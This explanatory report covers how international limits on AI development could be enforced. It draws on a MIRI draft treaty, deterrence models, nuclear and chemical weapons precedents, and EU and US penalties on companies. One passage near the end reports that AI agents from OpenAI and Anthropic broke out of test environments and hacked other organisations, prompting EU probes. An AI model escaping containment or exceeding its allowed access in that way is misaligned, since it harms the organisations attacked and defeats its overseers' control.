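# Enforcing International AI Agreements and Responding to Violations

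## What there is to enforce, and who could enforce it

Enforcement of an international agreement is what other states do after a violation to stop it, punish it or deter the next one. The agreements discussed here would limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), for instance by capping the computing power a developer may use to train a model. As of late November 2026, no publicly known binding agreement contains such a limit. Governments have concluded a human rights treaty on AI, founded a new organisation and signed several declarations. The presidents of the United States and China have also announced understandings, but neither government has published them. Any account of how enforcement would work therefore has to rely on draft treaties, simple models of deterrence, and older regimes for arms, trade, the environment and finance.

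### What governments have agreed so far

The agreement with the firmest legal standing is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it become parties and must keep the use of AI consistent with the three values in its title. Each party chooses its own measures, sets up its own oversight and reports to a conference of the parties. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose, and there are no sanctions. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence. The government projects that rivals would worry about most are therefore exempt, and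 the convention does not cap the size or capability of any model.

The United States and China, which lead the field, have agreed to less in writing. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a bilateral channel for AI incidents ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). The White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It is also unclear what notice each side would owe the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A government can hardly break a duty to notify when nobody has defined what triggers it, so for now the channel creates nothing to enforce. The channel was still not operational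 in mid-November, and the two governments relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told reporters that the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, their timing or how they would apply to the two countries, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote more cautiously of keeping the technology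 under human control and mentioned no specific limit on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech outlet Volný. The same article asks whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike, which an inspector would need to know first. The pledge on military operations extends one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

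Middle powers have asked for more. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (frontier models are the most capable at a given time). Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list, Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted, and the statement is not binding and sets no technical thresholds. The signatories want mandatory testing before companies release a model. They also ask United Nations members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control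 of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). That passage leaves open what the convened states would do to a state that crossed a threshold.

Two rival international groupings on AI have formed. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and India, announced the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, whose signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found China's own project, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China says will promote cooperation and global governance,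 according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Neither grouping commits its members to stop training any AI model. The American one still matters for enforcement because several of its members make or finance goods that a future enforcer might want to withhold.

### A draft treaty as the running example

A draft agreement with hard limits helps show what enforcement would involve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI is an American non-profit whose researchers expect AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction unless developers first learn to control it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive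 tasks, which is much narrower than the White House's use of the term.

The central limit is a compute threshold, a ceiling on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. By the estimates they use, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have prohibited both. Scher and colleagues justify such strict limits by arguing that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and that better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

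Because inspectors cannot count operations from outside a building, the draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. (An H100-equivalent is enough AI chips to match the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The limit makes large runs on unmonitored chips slow. If each chip sustains about 10^15 operations per second, roughly half its peak rate in low-precision work, 16 chips need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster a hundred times larger, with perhaps $50 million worth of chips, would get there in about a week if the chips worked together without losses. An enforcer who waits for the forbidden run to begin would therefore have very little time to respond, and would do better to treat the hidden chips as the violation. The limit is weaker against smaller runs, since a permitted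 cluster of 16 chips would pass the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, with no inspector on site.

Coalition governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them. They would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the rules impossible to verify. An Executive Council would oversee this work, starting with the United States and China and open to other members. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They let the United States and China each verify compliance by its own means, since neither would trust the other's word. They envisage responding to violations with measures ranging from export controls and sanctions to disrupting a prohibited project.

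Scher and colleagues argue for a global agreement because other developers would catch up quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries made a pact without global enforcement, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress everyone else. That is plausible for a state that depends on imported chips. It would help much less against a violator on the council, whose two founding members are the states best able to build what the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today, and that advances in AI methods could weaken one.

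### Detection and response

Suppose inspectors find 1,600 unregistered chips in a warehouse. With that detection, their work as verifiers is largely over. Governments must then decide whether it amounts to noncompliance, meaning a failure to meet an obligation, whether deliberate or caused by incapacity or a disputed reading of the text. Someone with authority has to issue a finding, a formal decision that the party is in noncompliance. Then some state has to act on the finding and bear the burden of doing so. In "After Detection—What?", a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article on arms control, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a government tempted to cheat worries less about discovery than about what others will do once they know.

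Nearly all the steps taken in 2026 belong to the first stage, detection. An incident channel carries information, and the institution in the Call for Control would verify and convene. In practice the two stages also depend on each other, because governments that expect no response have little reason to spend money on detection or expose intelligence sources for it.

### Who could respond

The most obvious enforcer is the injured state, the one whose rights the violation infringes. International law lets it take countermeasures against the violator, acts that would otherwise be unlawful, as long as they are proportionate and involve no force. The injured state is harder to identify when a government trains a forbidden model on its own soil, because no other state's territory or trade has suffered. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies such rules, included a rule drawn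 from disarmament in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under that rule, every party is injured when one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. A secret attempt to build superintelligence would fit that description well.

Most injured states could do little alone. A coalition can do more, particularly if its members control something the violator cannot make. The San Francisco signatories are the closest existing candidate, but they haven't agreed on any limit to enforce, and a coalition without China could restrain China only as an adversary. The MIRI draft includes China in the coalition, which widens its reach and gives China a say in every response.

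A treaty body, such as the draft's Executive Council, can turn one country's accusation into a finding that other governments accept, and it can suspend a member's rights under the treaty. It rarely has chips to withhold or soldiers to send, so it relies on its members to carry out its decisions.

The UN Security Council stands above these and can impose sanctions or authorise force with binding effect on all UN members. Any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a resolution. These two countries disagreed about institutions at the council's session on AI on 23 September 2026, where the American delegate opposed a global regulatory body and China's ambassador asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his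 country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Domestic courts are the last candidate. They may be the strongest against a company, because a judge can fine it or order it to stop. They need a national statute that turns the treaty's limits into law, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is no substitute. Courts are of little use where the government itself ordered the violation.

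### When a threat deters

Whoever the enforcer is, a simple calculation gives the strength of the threat. A state weighing a violation compares what it stands to gain with what it expects to lose, and the expected loss is the product of three quantities:

chance of detection × chance of response × cost imposed > gain

The middle term is the chance of a response once others have detected the violation. The threat deters when the left side, the expected loss from a violation, is larger than the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 0.7, the chance of response is 0.4 and the response would cause a loss of 100 in arbitrary units, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 28. That would not deter a state that expects to gain 40. If the chance of response rose to 0.6, the expected loss would be 42, which would deter it.

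In the same example, inspection achieves little by itself. Even with perfect detection, the original 0.4 chance of response makes the expected loss 40, so the violation breaks even. At the original chances of detection and response, the penalty would have to rise from 100 to about 143 to have the same effect. Governments are usually most reluctant to carry out harsher penalties, so raising the penalty may lower the chance of a response.

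That second term also combines several steps. A 0.4 chance of response could be a 0.8 chance that the evidence persuades other governments, multiplied by a 0.5 chance that persuaded governments act. A violator can target the weaker step, by casting doubt on the evidence or by dividing the coalition.

The model leaves out time, which is important for AI. It assumes that the penalty arrives while it can still hurt the violator. If a violator believes that a finished system would give it decisive military or economic power, sanctions that take two years to have an effect may count for almost nothing, and no realistic penalty may match the gain. A response that stops the project takes away the gain as well as imposing a penalty. In the first example, a response that imposes a penalty of 100 and also wipes out the gain of 40 brings the expected loss to 0.7 × 0.4 × 140 = 39.2, just short of deterring.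 The formula also depends on the violator's own estimates, so even good inspectors will not deter a government that is sure its secret is safe.

The chance of response could be as low as 0.4, even when governments have promised to act, because punishing a violator also harms the punisher. Before a violation, the threat is useful and easy to make. Afterwards, punishment cannot undo the violation, and the punisher would still have to bear the harm. A threat is credible when the target believes it will be carried out because doing so would serve whoever made it. For many threats, that is no longer true once a violation has happened.

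An exporter that refuses to sell chips, for example, loses the revenue and gives the buyer a reason to build its own industry. Trump made this argument in November, while also saying that he could accept selling China no chips at all. KJZZ quotes him as saying, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". His commerce secretary has favoured sales, while his treasury secretary has taken a harder line. This is ordinary trade policy, with no treaty to uphold, but a Chinese official estimating the chance of an American response to a future violation would surely consider it. The official would also consider the two countries' trade truce, which runs to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Punishing China with tariffs before then would mean giving up the truce.

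A coalition member that responds to a violation bears the burden alone, while every member benefits if the agreement is restored. Suppose stopping a violation would gain each of ten states 15 units, but the state that responds would lose 20. Together they would gain 150 and lose 20, yet any state acting alone would end up 5 units worse off, so each may wait for another to act. The states can avoid this by agreeing in advance to share the burden. One state may also choose to act alone if it expects to need its reputation for keeping promises in a later dispute, and values that reputation at more than the 5 units it would lose.

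The cost of enforcement also depends on the size of the target. A supplier loses only a few sales by cutting off a small state that imports all its chips. A major power can retaliate with tariffs or by withholding its own exports, and other states must consider those potential losses when deciding whether to punish it.

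## Establishing that a violation has occurred

The first evidence that a state has broken an agreement is usually weak. A satellite image might show a building with unusual cooling equipment, or an engineer might tell a foreign embassy about unregistered chips. Before other governments act on this evidence, someone has to ask the accused state for an explanation, get inspectors to the site, assess what they find, and reach a decision that others accept. The accused state can stall at any of these steps, and how well this works depends largely on who votes and how much proof they require.

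### The procedure in the MIRI draft

Suppose the clue concerns the warehouse with 1,600 unregistered chips, which no inspector has yet entered. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, any party can raise the concern without a vote or a minimum amount of evidence. That party notifies the accused government, the Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's staff of inspectors and experts. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. Scher and colleagues shortened the deadline for clarification from the 10 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they suspect that 5 may still be too long for AI.

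If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to adjudicate, and the Council can have the technical body gather documents or hold closed expert sessions. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, under Article X. The draft requires "credible information" for this request but does not define the term. Once the Council calls for the inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from a party may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave. The host and the accuser must both approve the inspectors, so the technical body keeps lists of acceptable people in advance. Inspectors may make at most 20 such visits a year in one party's territory unless the Council changes the number. The cap protects governments from harassment, but an accuser that suspects more than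 20 sites in one country would have to choose which ones to have inspected that year.

An accuser that waits for clarification and gets access the next day has used up six days, and a cluster of 1,600 chips could finish a forbidden training run in about a week. Article X lets a party request an inspection immediately, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's vote, and the warehouse inspection can't begin until the Council has voted.

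A founding member can also stop the process at that vote, because the Council approves challenge inspections only by consensus. The United States or China can therefore block an inspection on its own soil. A finding of violation presumably needs consensus too, because Article III requires it for all "proactive" Council decisions and Article XI gives no separate rule. The two founders need only agree with each other to act against a third country, although either could still shield an ally. Each superpower would also run its own verification, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both of them unfiltered, so in a dispute between the two, each government would in practice reach its own verdict.

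The technical body can order a pause in a monitored training run that shows worrying capabilities, and it can make owners switch off chips whose use it can't verify. These decisions stand unless a Council member vetoes them. A government that wants to protect its own laboratory would therefore have to cast a veto, whereas it can prevent an inspection by withholding agreement.

### How much proof is enough

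The draft asks for "credible evidence" before a state takes protective action, which can include sabotage or an air strike, and it names no standard of proof for the Council's finding. A single standard would suit these decisions badly, because the harm done by a mistake differs so much between them. A simple rule makes this clear. Let p be the probability that the accused state is guilty, W the harm from acting against an innocent state, and M the harm from leaving a guilty one alone. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to

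p > W / (W + M)

If a missed violation would do 20 units of harm and a needless inspection would do 1, inspectors should inspect once a violation is about 5% likely. If a mistaken air strike would do 60 units of harm, a strike is justified only once a violation is 75% likely.

Intelligence that seems strong often falls between those figures. Suppose 5% of the sites an agency monitors hide chips, and its methods flag 90% of those sites and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 sites, it will flag 45 that hide chips and 95 that don't, so only about a third of the flagged sites hide chips. That probability is easily high enough to justify an inspection but far too low to justify a strike.

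The rule becomes dangerous when M is enormous, as it would be if superintelligence could end human life. If M is 20,000 in the same units, the threshold for a strike falls to about 0.3%, and every site on the agency's list would qualify, flagged or not. That result is flawed because it leaves out the chance that a strike on a nuclear power starts a war, which would also raise W, and because it compares striking with doing nothing when a government could inspect first. Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser, reasoned similarly about Iraq in September 2002, when she said that the United States did not want the "smoking gun" to be a mushroom cloud.

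### The nuclear agency's vote

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, a political body, the Board of Governors, decides whether a state has broken its obligations. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the noncompliance and reports it to all members and to the UN Security Council. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a Board of 35 states, 13 of them chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected for two years. A finding of noncompliance needs only a simple majority of those voting, and no state has a veto.

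The agency's standard safeguards agreement also shifts the burden of proof by letting the Board report a state when the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board need not show that a diversion took place, so a government gains little by refusing inspections. In February 1993, relying partly on satellite images from the United States, the agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and within weeks the Board found it in noncompliance, although no inspector had seen inside. The MIRI draft has a similar rule for declared chips, which must be shut down if the technical body cannot verify their use, but no such rule for a government that turns inspectors away from an undeclared warehouse.

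The Statute does not define how serious a breach must be to count as non-compliance, and the Board has used that discretion. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium and, years earlier, separated some plutonium. The Board expressed concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. The next year it found Iran, whose secret work was far larger, in non-compliance. South Korea's cooperation and the tiny quantities were technical reasons for leniency, but South Korea was also an American ally, and other governments could not tell which of these had decided the matter.

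The Board can also find a violation too late to stop it. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. Syria let inspectors visit once and then refused further access, and the agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. The Board then found Syria in noncompliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, more than three years after the building was destroyed.

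### Naming the attacker in Syria

Scher and colleagues modeled their proposal on the rule for challenge inspections at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues explain that any party may demand such an inspection, inspectors can arrive at 12 hours' notice, and the host cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, inspectors can go only if its Council agrees, and the accused may be one of the two members voting. However, no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, probably because accusers feared exposing their sources, being proved wrong, or inviting a demand in return.

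Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more, according to AP (2026). At first, the OPCW's fact-finders could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used but had no authority to say who had used it. A joint team with the United Nations could say who was responsible until its mandate ended in November 2017, after Russia vetoed a renewal in the Security Council. In 2018, the parties to the convention, where Russia has no veto, voted to give an OPCW investigation team that power.

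The team's first report, in April 2020, attributed three attacks on the town of Latamenah in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", meaning that the evidence would lead a sensible person to believe the conclusion even if some doubt remained. According to the OPCW (2020), the investigators judged that only the highest military commanders could have ordered such attacks, but they could not establish the chain of command. Al-Monitor (2023) reported that for the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people, they examined 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images and models of how the gas spread. The OPCW (2023) published its attribution of the Douma attack almost five years after it happened.

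After the air force was named, penalising Syria took two political decisions. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had hidden, by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions, just over the required two-thirds of all Council members. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, suspended some of its rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran voted against but could not block the decision. Syria lost its votes and its rights to stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. It kept its seat at meetings and all its obligations, as the head of a Syrian human rights group explained (Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). The suspension came four years after the Latamenah attacks and did not persuade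 Bashar al-Assad's government to open its files.

After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors in. In October 2025, the OPCW's Executive Council welcomed this opportunity "after more than 11 years of obstruction" (*Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025). By May 2026, inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, which confirmed the technical staff's long-standing view that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

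Under the 2021 decision, Syria's rights could be restored only after the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every required measure. According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues that the staff had raised were still open at the end of June 2026. But the Conference had already provided a way around its condition in *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025), which allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made" and provided that the decision would not set a precedent. According to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026), the Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, citing a "change in circumstances". Rewarding a government that had opened its sites was sensible, but a future violator may still conclude that the conditions for lifting a penalty are negotiable,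 despite the provision on precedent.

The investigators continued to investigate older attacks. In January 2026, more than a year after Assad's government fell, the OPCW (2026) attributed a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita to a Syrian air force helicopter and traced it to its airbase. Such a finding can still help prosecutors, but it came too late to restrain Assad.

### When one state judges alone

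A government with good spies and satellites may decide not to wait for any of this. Iraq is the best-known warning against acting this way. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In November the Security Council declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament duties and sent inspectors back. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented American evidence to the Council, including claims about mobile biological laboratories and about aluminium tubes that he said were probably for enriching uranium.

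Both claims were wrong, and specialists had already doubted one of them. The claim about the laboratories rested mainly on the word of an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had told his story to German intelligence and later admitted inventing it. Experts at the American energy department had thought that the tubes were meant for artillery rockets. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no indication of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons, asked for a few more months. The invasion began on 20 March. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

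The analysts were suspicious because Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme from the IAEA before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors through the following decade. When its records did not account for old chemical stocks, many people therefore assumed that it still had them. Iraq and North Korea had both failed to prove their innocence. The IAEA Board treated North Korea's failure as grounds for referring the case to the Security Council, but American officials took Iraq's failure as evidence that the weapons existed.

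Secrecy makes unilateral findings hard to check. When the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, it kept much of the evidence classified, and allies had to take a good deal on trust. Some breaches can be established without secret intelligence. In January 2023, the State Department reported that Russia was violating New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, by refusing inspections and failing to attend the treaty's commission. The commission could not have ruled on the matter, since it decided by consensus between the two countries.

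Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a single state find that a violation has occurred and take protective action on credible evidence without a prior ruling. The Council reviews the action later. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade governments to wait. A founding member that acted alone could presumably block the Council from finding its action unjustified.

### What makes AI cases harder to judge

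A powerful AI model is much weaker evidence of a violation than a stockpile of sarin. States may not stockpile sarin, regardless of when it was made, and samples can identify it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published many of them. A laboratory that holds such a model could say that it finished the training before the agreement took effect. Inspectors would then need dated logs, which the laboratory controls.

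Counting the operations is no easier. Suppose inspectors know from electricity records that the 1,600 chips ran for ten days. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, the level of numerical detail the draft uses as its reference. At full speed, the cluster would have done about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, which is over the limit. At half speed, which is common in practice, it would have done about 7 × 10^23, which is under the limit, so the two governments could use the same records to support opposite conclusions.

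Governments could also dispute which computing counts towards the limit. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers and the developer then adjusts the model towards the better ones. Producing the answers can use more computing than the adjustments. Suppose a laboratory spends 8 × 10^22 operations on adjusting an existing model and 4 × 10^23 on producing answers. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, so the laboratory is within the limit if only the adjustments count, but uses almost five times the limit if both count. The draft's definition of training, "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", probably covers both, but a government defending its own company would surely dispute that.

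Scher and colleagues have closed some of these gaps. When developers use unusual numerical precision, the draft counts operations by whichever method gives the higher total. It also allows the technical body to rerun a declared workload and compare the results, which would expose many false declarations but not undeclared runs. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips is the easiest rule to judge, because inspectors can count chips in a room. However, chips count together if they share a building or a fast enough network connection, so an owner could keep fifteen in each of several buildings and claim that the groups never worked together. The draft forbids such splitting, but an accuser would have to prove that it was deliberate.

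Research has no physical threshold. Article VIII restricts work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence and permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. But a cheaper way to train a diagnostic model may work for any model. The technical body's research division would classify restricted research as controlled, meaning it may continue under monitoring, or prohibited, and could move the boundary as the field changes. Its evidence would come from interviews, auditors inside risky organisations and records of where researchers work. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. When a case depends on the meaning of words such as "materially", honest experts may disagree, and a majority vote would not show who was right.

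### Technical bodies and political ones

Past cases favour letting technical staff establish the facts. International inspectors were closer to the truth about Iraq in March 2003 than the American government was, and the OPCW's staff were right that Syria had hidden weapons. But before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret programme, because they had little authority to look elsewhere. Inspectors depend on tips from national intelligence agencies and on access, which the accused state can deny.

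Inspectors should not choose the penalty for a violation. They have no mandate to judge whether an unregistered warehouse justifies a trade war, and governments will not carry out a penalty they had no part in choosing. Courts could decide instead, but *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) found that states had seldom taken disputes about weapons treaties to the International Court of Justice. A case there can also take years, which is far too long when the violation is a training run.

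An AI agreement could let the technical body publish its findings, and its confidence in them, without the Council's permission. The Council would then decide whether the findings amounted to noncompliance and how to respond. The OPCW's investigators worked roughly like this in Syria, and Russia could not suppress their reports despite its opposition. The MIRI draft partly separates these roles. It lets the Director-General publish details of the technical body's model evaluations if this may reduce the risk of extinction, but any Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

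The draft could also adopt the chemical weapons rule in full, so that inspections go ahead unless a large majority objects, and the accused has no vote. That would require a Council much larger than two. The superpowers probably would not accept it. The United States and China both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on those terms, but the American law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Data centres that train the most advanced models, some of them for military customers, would be obvious candidates for such an exception.

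## Holding companies and other private actors to account

Only states can join a treaty, yet companies train most frontier models. A company that hid 1,600 chips in a warehouse would not itself have broken the MIRI draft, because the company is not a party to it. Governments reach the company through domestic law. The treaty gives the state a duty, the state carries it out by passing a law that binds everyone under its authority, a regulator looks for breaches, and the regulator or a court penalises the offender. If any of these steps is missing, the company faces no penalty at home.

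Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, each party promises not to permit forbidden training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Article IX requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency, and to change its statutes where necessary so that the agency can punish prohibited research severely enough to deter it. The agency would also stay in touch with researchers whose work comes close to the forbidden areas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier models, so an agency could know most of these by name.

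The United States has no such federal law. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills for compulsory audits, tests before release and powers to shut down dangerous systems, but Congress has passed none of them, according to Tam in *United States*.

### When a state answers for a company

International law does not normally treat a company's acts as those of its home state. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility make exceptions when a company exercises governmental authority, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its control, and when the state later adopts its conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, armed and trained the Contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because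 it had not been shown to have effective control of the operations concerned. Under these rules, a government would be responsible for a forbidden training run if it ordered the run, but not merely because it subsidised the laboratory or bought its models.

A state can be at fault for failing to stop a private actor. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the initial seizure only because it had failed to protect the building. The court treated the continued occupation as an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it.

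The duty to prevent private harm is usually one of due diligence, which means the state must make a serious effort but need not succeed. In 2011 the judges who handle seabed disputes under the law of the sea explained how this applies to a state that sponsors a private mining company. The state must adopt suitable laws and enforce them with care. If it does, it is not liable for damage the company still causes. The judges held rich and poor states to the same general standard because they feared that companies would otherwise register in "sponsoring States of convenience".

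Article V of the MIRI draft says that each party "ensures" that large chip clusters are in declared facilities. The Seabed Disputes Chamber read a similar phrase, "responsibility to ensure", as a duty of due diligence. On that reading, finding one hidden cluster would not by itself show that the host state had broken the agreement. Other governments would have to show that the host lacked adequate laws or inspectors, or that it did nothing after they warned it. Collecting that proof could take longer than the forbidden training run. The draft would be stricter if it made the host responsible for any undeclared cluster above a certain size, however hard it had tried to prevent one. Governments could then act on a count of chips, but they would sometimes penalise a state that smugglers had deceived.

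### Fines, licences, audits and prison

The European Union has gone furthest with fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines apply to providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, withhold information or refuse access to a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For practices that the Act bans, the limit rises to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

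A company with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk at most €600 million under Article 101. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of paying the full amount, its expected fine is €300 million, so it would still go ahead with a violation that it expects to earn €1 billion. A new laboratory with rich investors and no sales would risk only €15 million, roughly the price of 500 H100 chips.

The Commission can also evaluate a model with the help of independent experts (European Commission, *Article 92*) and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one (European Commission, *Article 93*). It gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

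The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, it had only requested information. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A treaty like the MIRI draft would need a law that applies earlier, because the training itself is the violation and the developer might never sell the model.

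California, New York and Illinois have passed their own AI laws, which are built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would add fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Daily fines suit prolonged breaches, such as refusing to file reports. They would do little against a forbidden training run that takes a week, because a first offender would owe at most $7 million.

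Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it starts training. The MIRI draft would require this for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have to submit its code and data for review, and could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved the run in writing. A regulator can also revoke a licence, which may deter a company with billions invested in data centres more than a fine would. But licensing restrains only developers who apply for a licence, so the state still needs a way to find the others.

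Audits can help hold companies to account. Tam reports that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. California has regulated the auditors instead. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, from 2029 they must register with the state and may not audit a company in which they have a financial interest, but developers do not have to hire one. Auditors see only what the client shows them, so audits work best alongside whistleblowers and unannounced inspections.

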